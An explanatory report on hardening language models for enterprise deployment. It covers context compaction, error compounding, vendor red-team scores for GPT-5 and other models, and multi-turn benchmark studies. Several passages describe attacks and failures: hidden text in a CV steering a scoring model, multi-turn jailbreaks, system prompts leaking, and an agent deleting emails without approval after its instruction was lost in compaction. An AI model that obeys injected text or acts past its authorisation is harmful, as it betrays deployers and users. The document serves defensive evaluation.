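# Hardening language models for enterprise use and long conversations

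## The model, the product built on it and the conversation

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies train the most capable general-purpose ones, known as frontier models. Far more companies build on a model that another company trained, using it in a customer-service chat, a search tool for staff or a purchasing workflow, where a conversation may run to dozens of messages. The company that trains the model is its developer, and the company that builds it into a product or business process is the deployer. Hardening is work that either company does on and around a model so that it fails less often and less harmfully in a particular use. The deployer's share of that work depends on what the developer supplies and what the product has to do.

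### The parts of a deployed system

The deployer starts from the raw model, which is the model as supplied through the developer's programming interface (API), without any of the deployer's own instructions or safeguards. The word "raw" is slightly misleading, because the developer has already trained the model to follow instructions and to decline certain requests. Some of the developer's rules also apply to every customer. When a Claude model refuses a request, for example, the response identifies the policy category that triggered the refusal, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. But no developer has taught its model a particular retailer's returns policy, or which of that retailer's staff may see a customer's address, so the deployer supplies this information through other parts of the system.

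| Part | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes each reply | The developer; the deployer picks the model and version |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of the conversation | The deployer |
| Retrieved documents | Put passages from manuals, emails or web pages in front of the model | The deployer picks the sources, but outsiders may write the text |
| Tools | Let the model query a database, send a message or issue a refund, which makes it an agent | The deployer, which grants the access |
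| Memory | Carries facts over from earlier exchanges | Mostly the deployer |
| Classifiers | Separate models that flag or block inputs, outputs or whole conversations | The developer runs its own; the deployer can add others |
| Logs | Keep a record of messages and tool use | Both |
| Human review | Lets staff approve, correct or take over | The deployer |

Defaults blur some of these lines. OpenAI saves API responses for 30 days unless the deployer switches storage off, but a deployer that wants to spot an attack probably needs more than that. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call. OpenAI's API will also carry a conversation forward, but OpenAI tells builders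 that it does not manage memory for them automatically.

A test of the raw model covers little beyond the first row of the table. A model that does badly on its own may be safe enough inside a product that gives it no tools and shows every draft to an employee. If the deployer has connected a model to a payments system with no spending limit, it may cause harm even if it did well in the test.

### What happens at each turn

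A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply to it. The model retains nothing between turns. Anthropic describes its interface as stateless, meaning that the deployer's software normally sends the full history with every request. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, which saves the deployer some programming, but the model still has to process the history again each turn. OpenAI bills all the earlier input in a chain of responses as input again each time.

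Suppose a customer writes to a furniture shop's assistant about a torn sofa cover. The first request to the model contains the system prompt, the tool definitions and the customer's message. The model replies that returns close after 14 days, but the shop allows 30. The second request repeats everything in the first and adds that reply and the customer's next message. By the tenth turn, the model has received the wrong figure as input nine times, and unless somebody has corrected it, nothing marks it as less trustworthy than the text around it.

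The model has no memory of what it wrote apart from the conversation history. Anthropic notes that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude, since a deployer can write them. Deployers can use this to show the model a sample answer, but a sentence planted in the history by any route can also influence later replies just as one the model wrote would.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), by Huang, Choshen and colleagues, shows this effect in real conversations. In one, a user asked for code to group data by one method and, some turns later, asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method and introduced a bug when it could see its earlier answer, but it wrote correct code when that answer was removed. The researchers call this carryover context pollution. They also found that 36.4% of the user turns they classified were self-contained,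 and that replacing the model's old replies with one-sentence summaries often did not reduce the quality of new ones.

Deleting the model's entire side of the transcript sometimes works in ordinary chat, but it fails badly once the model uses tools, because the results of its actions appear only in its own turns. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), by researchers from the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft, reports that every model tested this way on a simulated telecoms help desk scored zero. For tasks that the user's messages fully specified, the researchers had more success when a second model used only those messages to work out what the user wanted and rebuilt the conversation around it. When the second model could also see the assistant's replies, results were sometimes worse than with no intervention, even if it was told to rely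 only on what the user had stated. A deployer that uses one model to check another may have the same problem.

### When the transcript outgrows the window

The context window is the text a model can take into account when it writes its next reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a capacity of one million tokens for its recent models and 200,000 for others. The system prompt, messages, documents, tool definitions, tool results and the reply in progress all count toward this limit. A support chat will rarely fill such a window, but an agent working through files for hours can. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, which it calls context rot.

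When a conversation no longer fits in the model's context window, the request may simply fail. This is the default in OpenAI's API reference, as quoted by a contributor to *Conversations API*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The alternative setting drops items from the beginning of the conversation, which is often where the user explained the task. A third option is compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a summary that Claude writes on the server. At OpenAI, the deployer sets the threshold for compaction, and the result is an encrypted item that people are not meant to read, so the deployer cannot check it for a missing instruction.

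Instructions can be lost when a conversation is compacted into a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without their approval. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, they told it to continue without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction in the next message reduced the number to 13, which is still unsafe. Across a wider set of tests, the summarising methods kept 17% of such instructions on average. Most of those methods used smaller open models, and many of the transcripts were assembled from separate conversations, so this average is a poor guide to any particular product.

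Frontier models lose less information, but of the same kind. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on a programming task whose opening message set three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Task scores often barely changed, because an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but it can't recover a rule that was given only in the chat. A deployer that checks only whether tasks get finished would therefore miss the loss. Their set-up restored the system prompt after each summary, which is a good reason to put permanent rules there, but instructions that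 users give during the conversation are still at risk.

### How small errors add up

Take a process of 20 steps, say an insurance claim that an agent checks, prices and files. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 succeed with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82%. Nearly one claim in five contains a mistake somewhere. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same formula round to ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level:

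success after *t* steps = *p*^*t*, so the longest task at success rate *s* is about ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the reliability of a single step. A model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps when *p* is 99%, and about 693 when *p* is 99.9%. Small gains in per-step reliability therefore let a model complete much longer tasks.

The formula assumes that steps are independent, that *p* never changes and that nobody repairs a mistake. In a conversation, all three assumptions are doubtful. Dependence alone does limited damage. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the share of runs without an error must lie between 80%, when no two errors fall in the same run, and 99%, when every run with an error fails at all 20 steps. A falling *p* does much more damage. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of looking up a number and adding it to a running total, and all but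 the smallest did almost perfectly on the first step. A model that stayed at 99% would complete 15 steps without an error in 86% of runs. The best model in this test, when answering without reasoning first, fell below 50% within 15 steps.

To find out why, they rewrote the history so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made next, and larger models were at least as prone to this. Models trained to reason before answering were largely unaffected, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. That is encouraging for current frontier models, most of which can reason this way. However, adding numbers is far simpler than handling a claim, and Huang and colleagues saw context pollution in reasoning models too.

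Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, isolated how a model carries a single error forward. A small open model kept a numbered ledger and made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps when left undisturbed. Serval then changed one of the model's past lines so that the count was ten too high, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count, typically after one step. The transcript can therefore reinforce correct behaviour as strongly as it reinforces errors, and a reliable outside source, such as an order database that the software consults at every turn, can stop the model from repeating an error. Customers who notice mistakes also interrupt some errors.

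### Losing the thread and being steered

The discussion so far has covered cooperative conversations, in which everyone wants the task to go well but the model loses track of it or of its instructions. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* cites one set of simulations in which performance dropped by an average of 39% from single-turn to multi-turn conversations. In an adversarial conversation, somebody steers the model towards an outcome the deployer does not want. Deployers need to measure the two kinds of failure differently. They can estimate how often cooperative failures happen by sampling ordinary traffic. But an attacker looks for the weak spot and tries again after failing, so a low failure rate among ordinary customers is weak evidence of what a determined person could obtain.

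A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to do what its developer or deployer has forbidden. If a bank instructs its assistant never to recommend individual shares, and a customer's messages get it to name one to buy, those messages are a jailbreak, even though the same recommendation would be unremarkable in a newspaper.

In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions contained in material it reads. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. One candidate, who has no access to the system, adds hidden text to their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model approves it, through no fault of the recruiter.

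Sources define prompt injection differently. According to SC Media, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, defines it as any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways, and divides it into direct and indirect forms. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* treats jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and injection as one method of reaching it. The narrower sense, in which the instructions arrive in a document, email or web page, is more useful to a deployer because it shows that the defence belongs in a different place, since refusing service to a hostile customer does not stop malicious instructions in an attachment.

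Injection is hard to rule out because a language model receives commands and data as one run of tokens and predicts what comes next. Database software can keep the two apart, so that a customer's name never runs as a command. Developers can train a language model to give some instructions priority, and deployers can label outside material as data, but David C argues that these measures impose a distinction the technology itself does not make, and that injection may never be fully preventable. He advises limiting what the model can do if an injection succeeds.

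### What "ready for enterprise use" could mean

A buyer who asks whether a model is ready may want to know whether it answers correctly, treats two customers with the same problem the same way, stays within its job, keeps what it has been shown confidential, or withstands attacks. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, an assistant can quote the refund policy perfectly and still reveal one customer's order history to another, and a model that refuses nearly every request resists attacks but is useless to customers.

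Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between the first two. A model that always gets nine kinds of request right and always gets the tenth wrong scores 90%, as does a model that fails at random on a tenth of all requests. A deployer can send the tenth kind of request to a person, but can't do the same for random failures because it can't predict which requests will fail. Some evaluations therefore run the same task repeatedly to tell the two cases apart.

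Engineers in other fields have long separated reliability from ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety-critical industries to define four dimensions of reliability: consistency, robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are). It argues that all four are independent of capability, so a more capable model is not necessarily more reliable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory, and points out that most of an agent's failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, a difference that an average failure rate does not show.

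Whether a model is ready therefore depends on how it will be used. The same model may be ready to draft replies that an employee reads before sending but unready to issue refunds by itself, because the employee can correct a wrong figure in a minute, while a wrong refund costs money. For some uses, no amount of hardening may be enough. David C writes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

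## Security firms' tests of newly released models

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and promoted it to businesses as its most capable model yet. A day later SPLX, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, called the raw model "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box". SPLX based this verdict on red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. Its phrase soon appeared in headlines such as SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' for Enterprise*. A launch test of this kind may be the first outside evidence available to a company choosing a model.

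### The GPT-5 results

*GPT-5 Under Fire* (SPLX, 2025) tested GPT-5 against more than 1,000 attack scenarios in three configurations: with no system prompt, with a short set of generic safety instructions, and with a "hardened" system prompt generated by SPLX's own software. It also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, against the same scenarios. The security score covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to reach sensitive data. The safety score covers harmful content and misuse, and the "business alignment" score covers whether the model keeps to the job its deployer set. Higher scores are better.

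| Model and system prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, none | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| GPT-5, basic | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| GPT-5, hardened | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o, none | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| GPT-4o, hardened | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

In a fourth category, hallucination and trustworthiness, GPT-5 scored 100 with either prompt, and SPLX gave no score for the raw model.

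Most press figures match this table. One exception is CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), which gives 2.4% for raw security where SPLX has 2.26%. The often-repeated comparison of 97% with 55% uses each model's overall score under hardening. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* misread the overall scores by subtracting them from 100, and reported that attacks on the raw model succeeded 89% of the time. An attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that a judge counts as successful, while SPLX's overall score also reflects answers that were merely off-topic. VentureBeat later wrote that the 89% fell below 1% within two weeks of patching, but it cites no retest, and SPLX's report predates any such patch.

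OpenAI did not dispute the individual scores. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongReject, a jailbreak-resistance benchmark developed by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and that it was continually improving its safeguards. GPT-5's system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, describes more than 9,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers and experts. Microsoft said its own red team had found that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's chief technology officer, called the model's performance "terrible" and suggested that the two companies had probably run a narrow set of tests with little relevance to industry.

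Both accounts could be partly right. A model can refuse most requests for dangerous information and still fail a test of whether it answers only questions about insurance. The safety score of 13.57 is harder to reconcile with the developer's account, because that category covers harmful content. SPLX also published an example in which GPT-5 complied with a disguised request for such content.

In the same week, NeuralTrust, another AI security firm, reported that it had led GPT-5 to produce illicit instructions through a conversation in which no single message was overtly malicious. The firm argued that filters that screen each prompt separately miss intent spread over several turns. The result shows that such an attack can work, but not how often, because NeuralTrust gave no success rate. OpenAI had not yet responded to the firm when Dataconomy (2025) reported the result.

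### What "business alignment" measures

SPLX's business alignment category covers refusing tasks outside the assistant's domain, not promoting competitors and not leaking information. A furniture shop's assistant would score lower if it wrote a customer's school essay, recommended a rival's sofas or recited its confidential instructions.

GPT-5's score of 1.74 is close to meaningless, however, because a raw model has no instructions from a shop and so has no reason to turn down the essay. Any helpful model should score close to zero on such a test. GPT-4o scored 0, as did xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 in SPLX's other tests that summer. In September, SPLX conceded in *Deepseek-V3.1 AI Red Teaming* (2025) that it cannot fully test for leaked context or competitor promotion without a system prompt. By October, when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for *How Safe Is Anthropic’s “Safest” Model?*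 (2025), it had stopped giving raw models a business alignment score.

When the model has a system prompt, the category measures something a deployer cares about, though not always a security hole. A shop's assistant that writes a school essay uses some computing time and may embarrass the shop, whereas one that reveals another customer's address has caused a data breach. A buyer can't tell from a single score for the category which of these happened.

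The overall verdict on the raw model has a similar weakness, because nobody ships a model without a system prompt as a finished product. *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025), which the firm published under its earlier name, SplxAI, compares the raw configuration to hobbyists' scripts and misconfigured developer keys, and the basic prompt to a standard production chatbot. By that comparison, the relevant figure for a buyer is GPT-5's security score of 43.27 with the basic prompt. That score is about 9 points below GPT-4o's with the same kind of prompt, and low enough to justify concern without the raw model's more dramatic 2.26.

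SPLX probably wrote the basic prompt for GPT-5 itself, because it wrote the one for its tests of other models, basing it on the security instructions that software companies serving finance usually write. But SPLX describes the GPT-5 prompt as generic in one place and as OpenAI's own in another, and CyberInsider took it to be OpenAI's.

### Private tests by firms that sell the remedy

SPLX and NeuralTrust both gain if buyers conclude that new models are unsafe without help. SPLX sells red teaming, prompt hardening and software that blocks unsafe output, and its GPT-5 report ends by inviting readers to book a scan. NeuralTrust's account ends by recommending red teaming and an AI gateway, which is software that inspects traffic between users and a model. This incentive still exists. SPLX's benchmarking product now carries the name of Zscaler, a larger security company, according to CyberSecTools'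 *Zscaler SPLX AI Model Security*. Zscaler (2026) advertises hardened prompts and other fixes that cut exposure "by up to 90%".

A commercial interest doesn't make a measurement wrong, but it matters more here because outsiders can't repeat the test. SPLX published a few examples but not the full set of scenarios, the rules for judging a reply or the weights behind the overall score. Zscaler's *LLM Benchmarking for AI apps* says users of its platform can see every simulated attack and response, so a paying customer could check the results. Everyone else has to look for inconsistencies in the published figures, which contain several.

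The overall score is one of them. Hardening raised GPT-5's security score by 12 points and its business alignment by 24, and lowered safety by less than 6, yet the overall score fell from 57 to 55. If that score is a weighted average, safety must count for more than twice as much as security. The fall is also too small to mean much. Treating the score as a simple share of 1,000 independent tests, the usual 95% margin of error is

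1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 points either way.

The 42-point gap between the two hardened models is far too large to be explained by luck in which attacks succeeded. But the formula does not account for the possibility that the attacks were an unfair selection.

Scores for the same model also changed between reports. SplxAI gave raw GPT-4o 33.78 on security in July 2025 and 81.95 in August, without explaining the difference. Oddly, GPT-4o's August score fell to 52.37 when it was given a basic system prompt. The firm's test of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a smaller drop, which it attributed to the broader set of attacks it runs when a system prompt is present. If the same was true in August, the raw and basic scores in the table come from different sets of attacks.

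The judging can also be strict. In one of the October tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an insurer's assistant and a user mentioned a suspicious web address. Claude replied that the site was unrelated to the insurer and that something might have redirected the user's browser. SPLX presented this as a vulnerability to phishing because the reply repeated an address that was not on the approved list. That rule is defensible, since chat software may turn any address into a clickable link, but many deployers would have been happy with the answer.

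### How much the system prompt helped

The comparison between configurations is more useful than any single score. Each model serves as its own control, so a difference between its basic and hardened scores reflects the prompt more than the model. SPLX's tests of five other models in 2025, which include those in SPLX's *GLM-4.5. Can It Pass the Enterprise AI Security Test* (2025), gave these results:

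| Model | Security, basic → hardened | Safety, basic → hardened | Business alignment, basic → hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 90.74 → 93.60 | 98.81 → 100 | 86.18 → 98.20 |
| Kimi K2 | 44.56 → 59.52 | 65.08 → 82.70 | 72.52 → 86.39 |
| GLM-4.5 | 54.11 → 95.48 | 98.94 → 99.86 | 96.41 → 99.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.07 → 72.60 | 90.35 → 98.53 | 57.74 → 84.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.91 → 82.65 | 96.43 → 100 | 70.95 → 93.40 |

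Hardening improved security and business alignment in all seven models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and improved safety in every model except GPT-5. Security gains ranged from about 3 points for Grok 4 to about 44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one exchange, Claude with the basic prompt told a user about the internal premium formulas and risk algorithms mentioned in its instructions. With the hardened prompt, it listed only the kinds of insurance it could help with.

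Adding a basic prompt often made a bigger difference. Grok 4 scored 0.42 on safety with no prompt and 98.81 with a basic one. Differences in the attacks used may explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it. Even a few dozen lines of sensible instructions probably prevent many of the failures found when a model is tested without them.

The hardened scores are likely to be optimistic. SplxAI says its tool looks at which attacks got through, rewrites the prompt and retests until the model resists those same attacks. A real attacker can try attacks that the prompt wasn't rewritten to resist. VentureBeat describes an October 2025 study of 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

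SPLX also didn't report how often a hardened assistant turned away legitimate customers, so some of the gain may come from refusing too much. The maker of a prompt-rewriting tool did track wrongful refusals in a 2026 benchmark, *How well do today's frontier and small LLMs defend their system prompts*. It reports that leading models withstood between 53% and 91% of attacks on their system prompts before rewriting. Afterwards, 23 of 24 results were at 94% or better, and wrongful refusals stayed within the limit the maker had set. The maker suggests that the models that follow instructions most readily are both the easiest to attack and the quickest to improve. This would fit Grok 4's rise from near zero, but the toolmaker, like SPLX, was testing a remedy it sells.

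GPT-5 improved much less than most models. Even with a prompt that SPLX's software had tuned against the test's own attacks, it lost close to half of the security points, while GPT-4o scored 94.40. A company that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and kept its old instructions could have ended up with a less secure product, so a change of model calls for a new test.

### Launch tests of 2026 models

Some later testers have been more open about their methods. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the network company Cisco, tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single-message attacks each. It states that the tests measured base models, not products with system prompts and filters, and its margins of error are at most about 2 points. Attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 64.91% against Amazon's Nova Micro, and the ranking changed when the attacks ran over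 several turns. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the single-message rate from 34.15% to 23.98%, so the deployer's settings matter as well as its prompt. Cisco sells AI security too. Its team deliberately included attacks that tend to work, so these rates don't estimate how often real users would succeed.

F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of another security vendor, publishes a monthly index of resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. Its scores show that a private measure can be unstable. Between July and August 2026, Grok 4.3's score rose from 16.25 to 70.28, and the score of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, rose from 46.58 to 74.65. A developer can quietly update a model it hosts but can't alter copies people have already downloaded, so at least the 28-point rise for GLM-5.2 probably came from a change in the test or in how F5 ran the model.

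Newer versions don't reliably score higher on this index either. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.42 in May, but F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 as entering at 65.35. On a version of the leaderboard that also includes the newer GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.4 scored 93.21 and GPT-6 Luna scored 89.15.

Tests by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit with no product to sell, support some of F5's ordering. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough to find one that worked in every domain tested on Grok 4.5, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro took under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and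 put the likely cost above $14,000. F5's August index also ranked Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had by then suspended and brought back, highest at 98.01 and Grok 4.5 lowest at 45.20. Because the two testers had different methods and incentives, their agreement on the extremes makes the ranking more trustworthy than either set of numbers.

FAR.AI cautions that its figures are a lower bound, because it held back some of its attacks and a skilled attacker would find more. It tested only whether models would help with chemical, biological, cyber and similar attacks, so the results are of little use to a retailer worried mainly about an assistant that invents discounts.

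Governments also test new models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2 after its release in June 2026 and called its safeguards mixed. The model would help an agent develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. It also appeared potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. A company that wants GLM-5.2 to read incoming email can directly use the hijacking finding, but not an index score of 46.58 or 74.65.

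## Simulated users who reveal a task bit by bit

Launch tests like SPLX's measure what a hostile user can get out of a model. Most customers are not hostile, but they rarely put everything the model needs into their first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared how models did on the same tasks given all at once or in pieces, and found that scores were on average 39% lower in pieces. The paper won a best-paper award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Outsiders can repeat this test, unlike SPLX's, because the code is public (Microsoft, *Lost in Conversation*).

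### Cutting a request into shards

One task is a school word problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know when he will have 60. The researchers cut it into five short messages, which they call shards. The first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. The other four mention his sister, his hourly rate, his target and the melting.

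Suppose the messages arrive in that order. After the fourth, the natural answer is 60 / 20 = 3 hours. The fifth changes it, because 2 every 15 minutes is 8 an hour and the pile grows by only 12:

60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours

A model that had waited would do this calculation once, but one that has already answered "3 hours" has to discard that answer, which assumed no melting, and start again. It might instead just add the 1.2 hours needed to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in 3 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. That answer is plausible but too low, because it ignores the snowballs that melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

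To produce many shards, the researchers had GPT-4o split each instruction and reword the parts. The first shard had to state the goal, and the rest had to make sense in any order. They kept an instruction only if models scored at least 80% as well on the rejoined shards as on the original, even with the shards shuffled. Two of the researchers then checked every set by hand.

A second model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation and rewording it to sound natural. If the tested model asks whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user can reply with that shard. GPT-4o-mini also classifies each reply as an answer attempt or something else, such as a clarifying question, and extracts any answer for grading. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out. The tested model gets no warning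 that the request will come in pieces. The researchers inspected 200 conversations and found that mistakes by these helper models had hurt the tested model in about 2% of them.

Each task ran under three conditions:

- **Full:** the original instruction in one message.
- **Concat:** all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- **Sharded:** one shard per turn.

Concat is the control. If a model does well on Full and Concat but badly on Sharded, the rewording can't explain the loss.

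The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), marks leniently by giving each conversation the score of its best attempt. A model that first answers "3 hours" and later gives the correct answer, 5 hours, gets full marks, although a customer might have acted on the first answer.

### Average score, aptitude and unreliability

Language models choose each word partly at random, so the same conversation can go well once and badly the next time. The researchers ran every instruction ten times and computed three numbers from the scores *S*, which range from 0 to 100:

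average performance *P* = the mean of *S*

aptitude *A* = the 90th percentile of *S*

unreliability *U* = the 90th percentile of *S* minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability is how far a bad run falls below a good one. A model that scores 60 on all ten runs and one that scores 100 on six and 0 on four both average 60. The steady model has an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0, while the erratic one has 100 for both. The erratic model can already do the task, so a second attempt or an automatic check on the answer may be enough, whereas a deployer using the steady one needs a better model.

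In four of the six tasks, an answer is either right or wrong. For those tasks, average unreliability is roughly the share of instructions that a model gets right several times and wrong several times in ten runs.

### Results for 15 models

The main experiment covered 600 instructions and 15 models, with ten runs in each condition. That came to more than 200,000 conversations, at a cost of about $5,000. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested, had these average scores:

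| Task | What the model had to produce | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database | A database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Actions | Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths | The answer to a school word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summary | A summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

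Nearly every model did worse on nearly every task when it received the task in shards. Models lost an average of 39% of their Full score, not 39 points. Concat scores averaged 95.1% of Full, so rewording accounts for little of the loss.

Stronger models held up no better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 65.9% of its Full performance and the small Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. The two models that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64.1% and 60.8%. Laban and colleagues found that these two wrote replies about a third longer than the others, which gave them more room for assumptions. In the running-total experiment of Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, reasoning protected models from their own past errors. The results may differ because those models knew the whole task from the start.

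Aptitude fell by 16% between Full and Sharded, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs of the same sharded instruction differed by 50 points on average. In single-turn tests, the more able models were also more reliable, but in sharded conversations all 15 models were about equally unreliable. A buyer can therefore learn very little from one successful demonstration about how the next customer's conversation will go.

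### How early answers affect later ones

Laban and colleagues searched the transcripts for explanations and proposed four.

1. **Models answer too soon.** On the code and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.
2. **They build on their earlier attempts.** Answers grew with each attempt, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than single-turn answers. Even the correct programs were 27% longer.
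3. **They neglect the middle of the conversation.** In the summary task, which supplied new documents at every turn, 20% of the citations in an eighth-turn summary were to documents from turn 8, against 8% for turn 2 or 3.
4. **They write too much.** On five of the six tasks, the conversations with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest.

All four rest on correlations, and the first may be partly an artefact. A conversation stops at the first correct answer, so a correct first attempt always comes in the last turn. It would therefore always count as late if the researchers measured progress against the turns that actually took place.

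The evidence for the second cause is better because later researchers tested it by editing the transcripts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 finished sharded conversations and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". They kept the user's messages and had the same model write its last reply again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but many individual results changed in both directions. On the right-or-wrong tasks, 303 of 595 failed conversations now succeeded, and 195 of 1,329 successful ones now failed. Scores rose by 22.3 points on the tool-calling task and fell by 13.3 on the coding task, perhaps because a draft program is worth keeping even when parts of it are wrong.

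Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction. In 63.7% of these, changing a single reply improved the result. Some of that is luck, since a failed conversation may succeed on a second try without any edit. To account for this, they reran 40 conversations with and without the edits, using the open model Qwen3-14B, and the edited versions scored 8.5 points higher on average. The harmful replies were no more likely to be recent than old, so a deployer can't remove the problem by trimming one end of the transcript.

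### Later models and document search

Laban's team repeated the test in February 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward. The drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, whose headline gives 33% as a maximum. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python task. The real improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes a comparison with Concat, while the original 39% was measured against Full. Against Concat, the original drop was about 36%.

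In September 2026 Li and colleagues reported a rerun on all six tasks. Between Full and Sharded, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so the two set-ups must differ in some important way and their figures are not comparable. Within the rerun, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% fewer points than GPT-4o, which is real progress but leaves a gap that customers would notice. Grok 4.5 scored highest on full instructions but did not have the smallest loss, so an ordinary benchmark would not have identified the steadiest model. The GPT-6 models are newer than either rerun.

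Many business assistants look up company documents before they answer, and revealing a task bit by bit can impair the search as well as the model's answer. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, took 750 questions that each require facts from several documents and split them into parts revealed over several messages. They simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models and seven retrieval systems, plus a baseline with no retrieval. Answer quality fell by an average of 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. Searching with all the messages is therefore an easy improvement for most retrieval systems, although one keyword-based method did better with the latest message alone.

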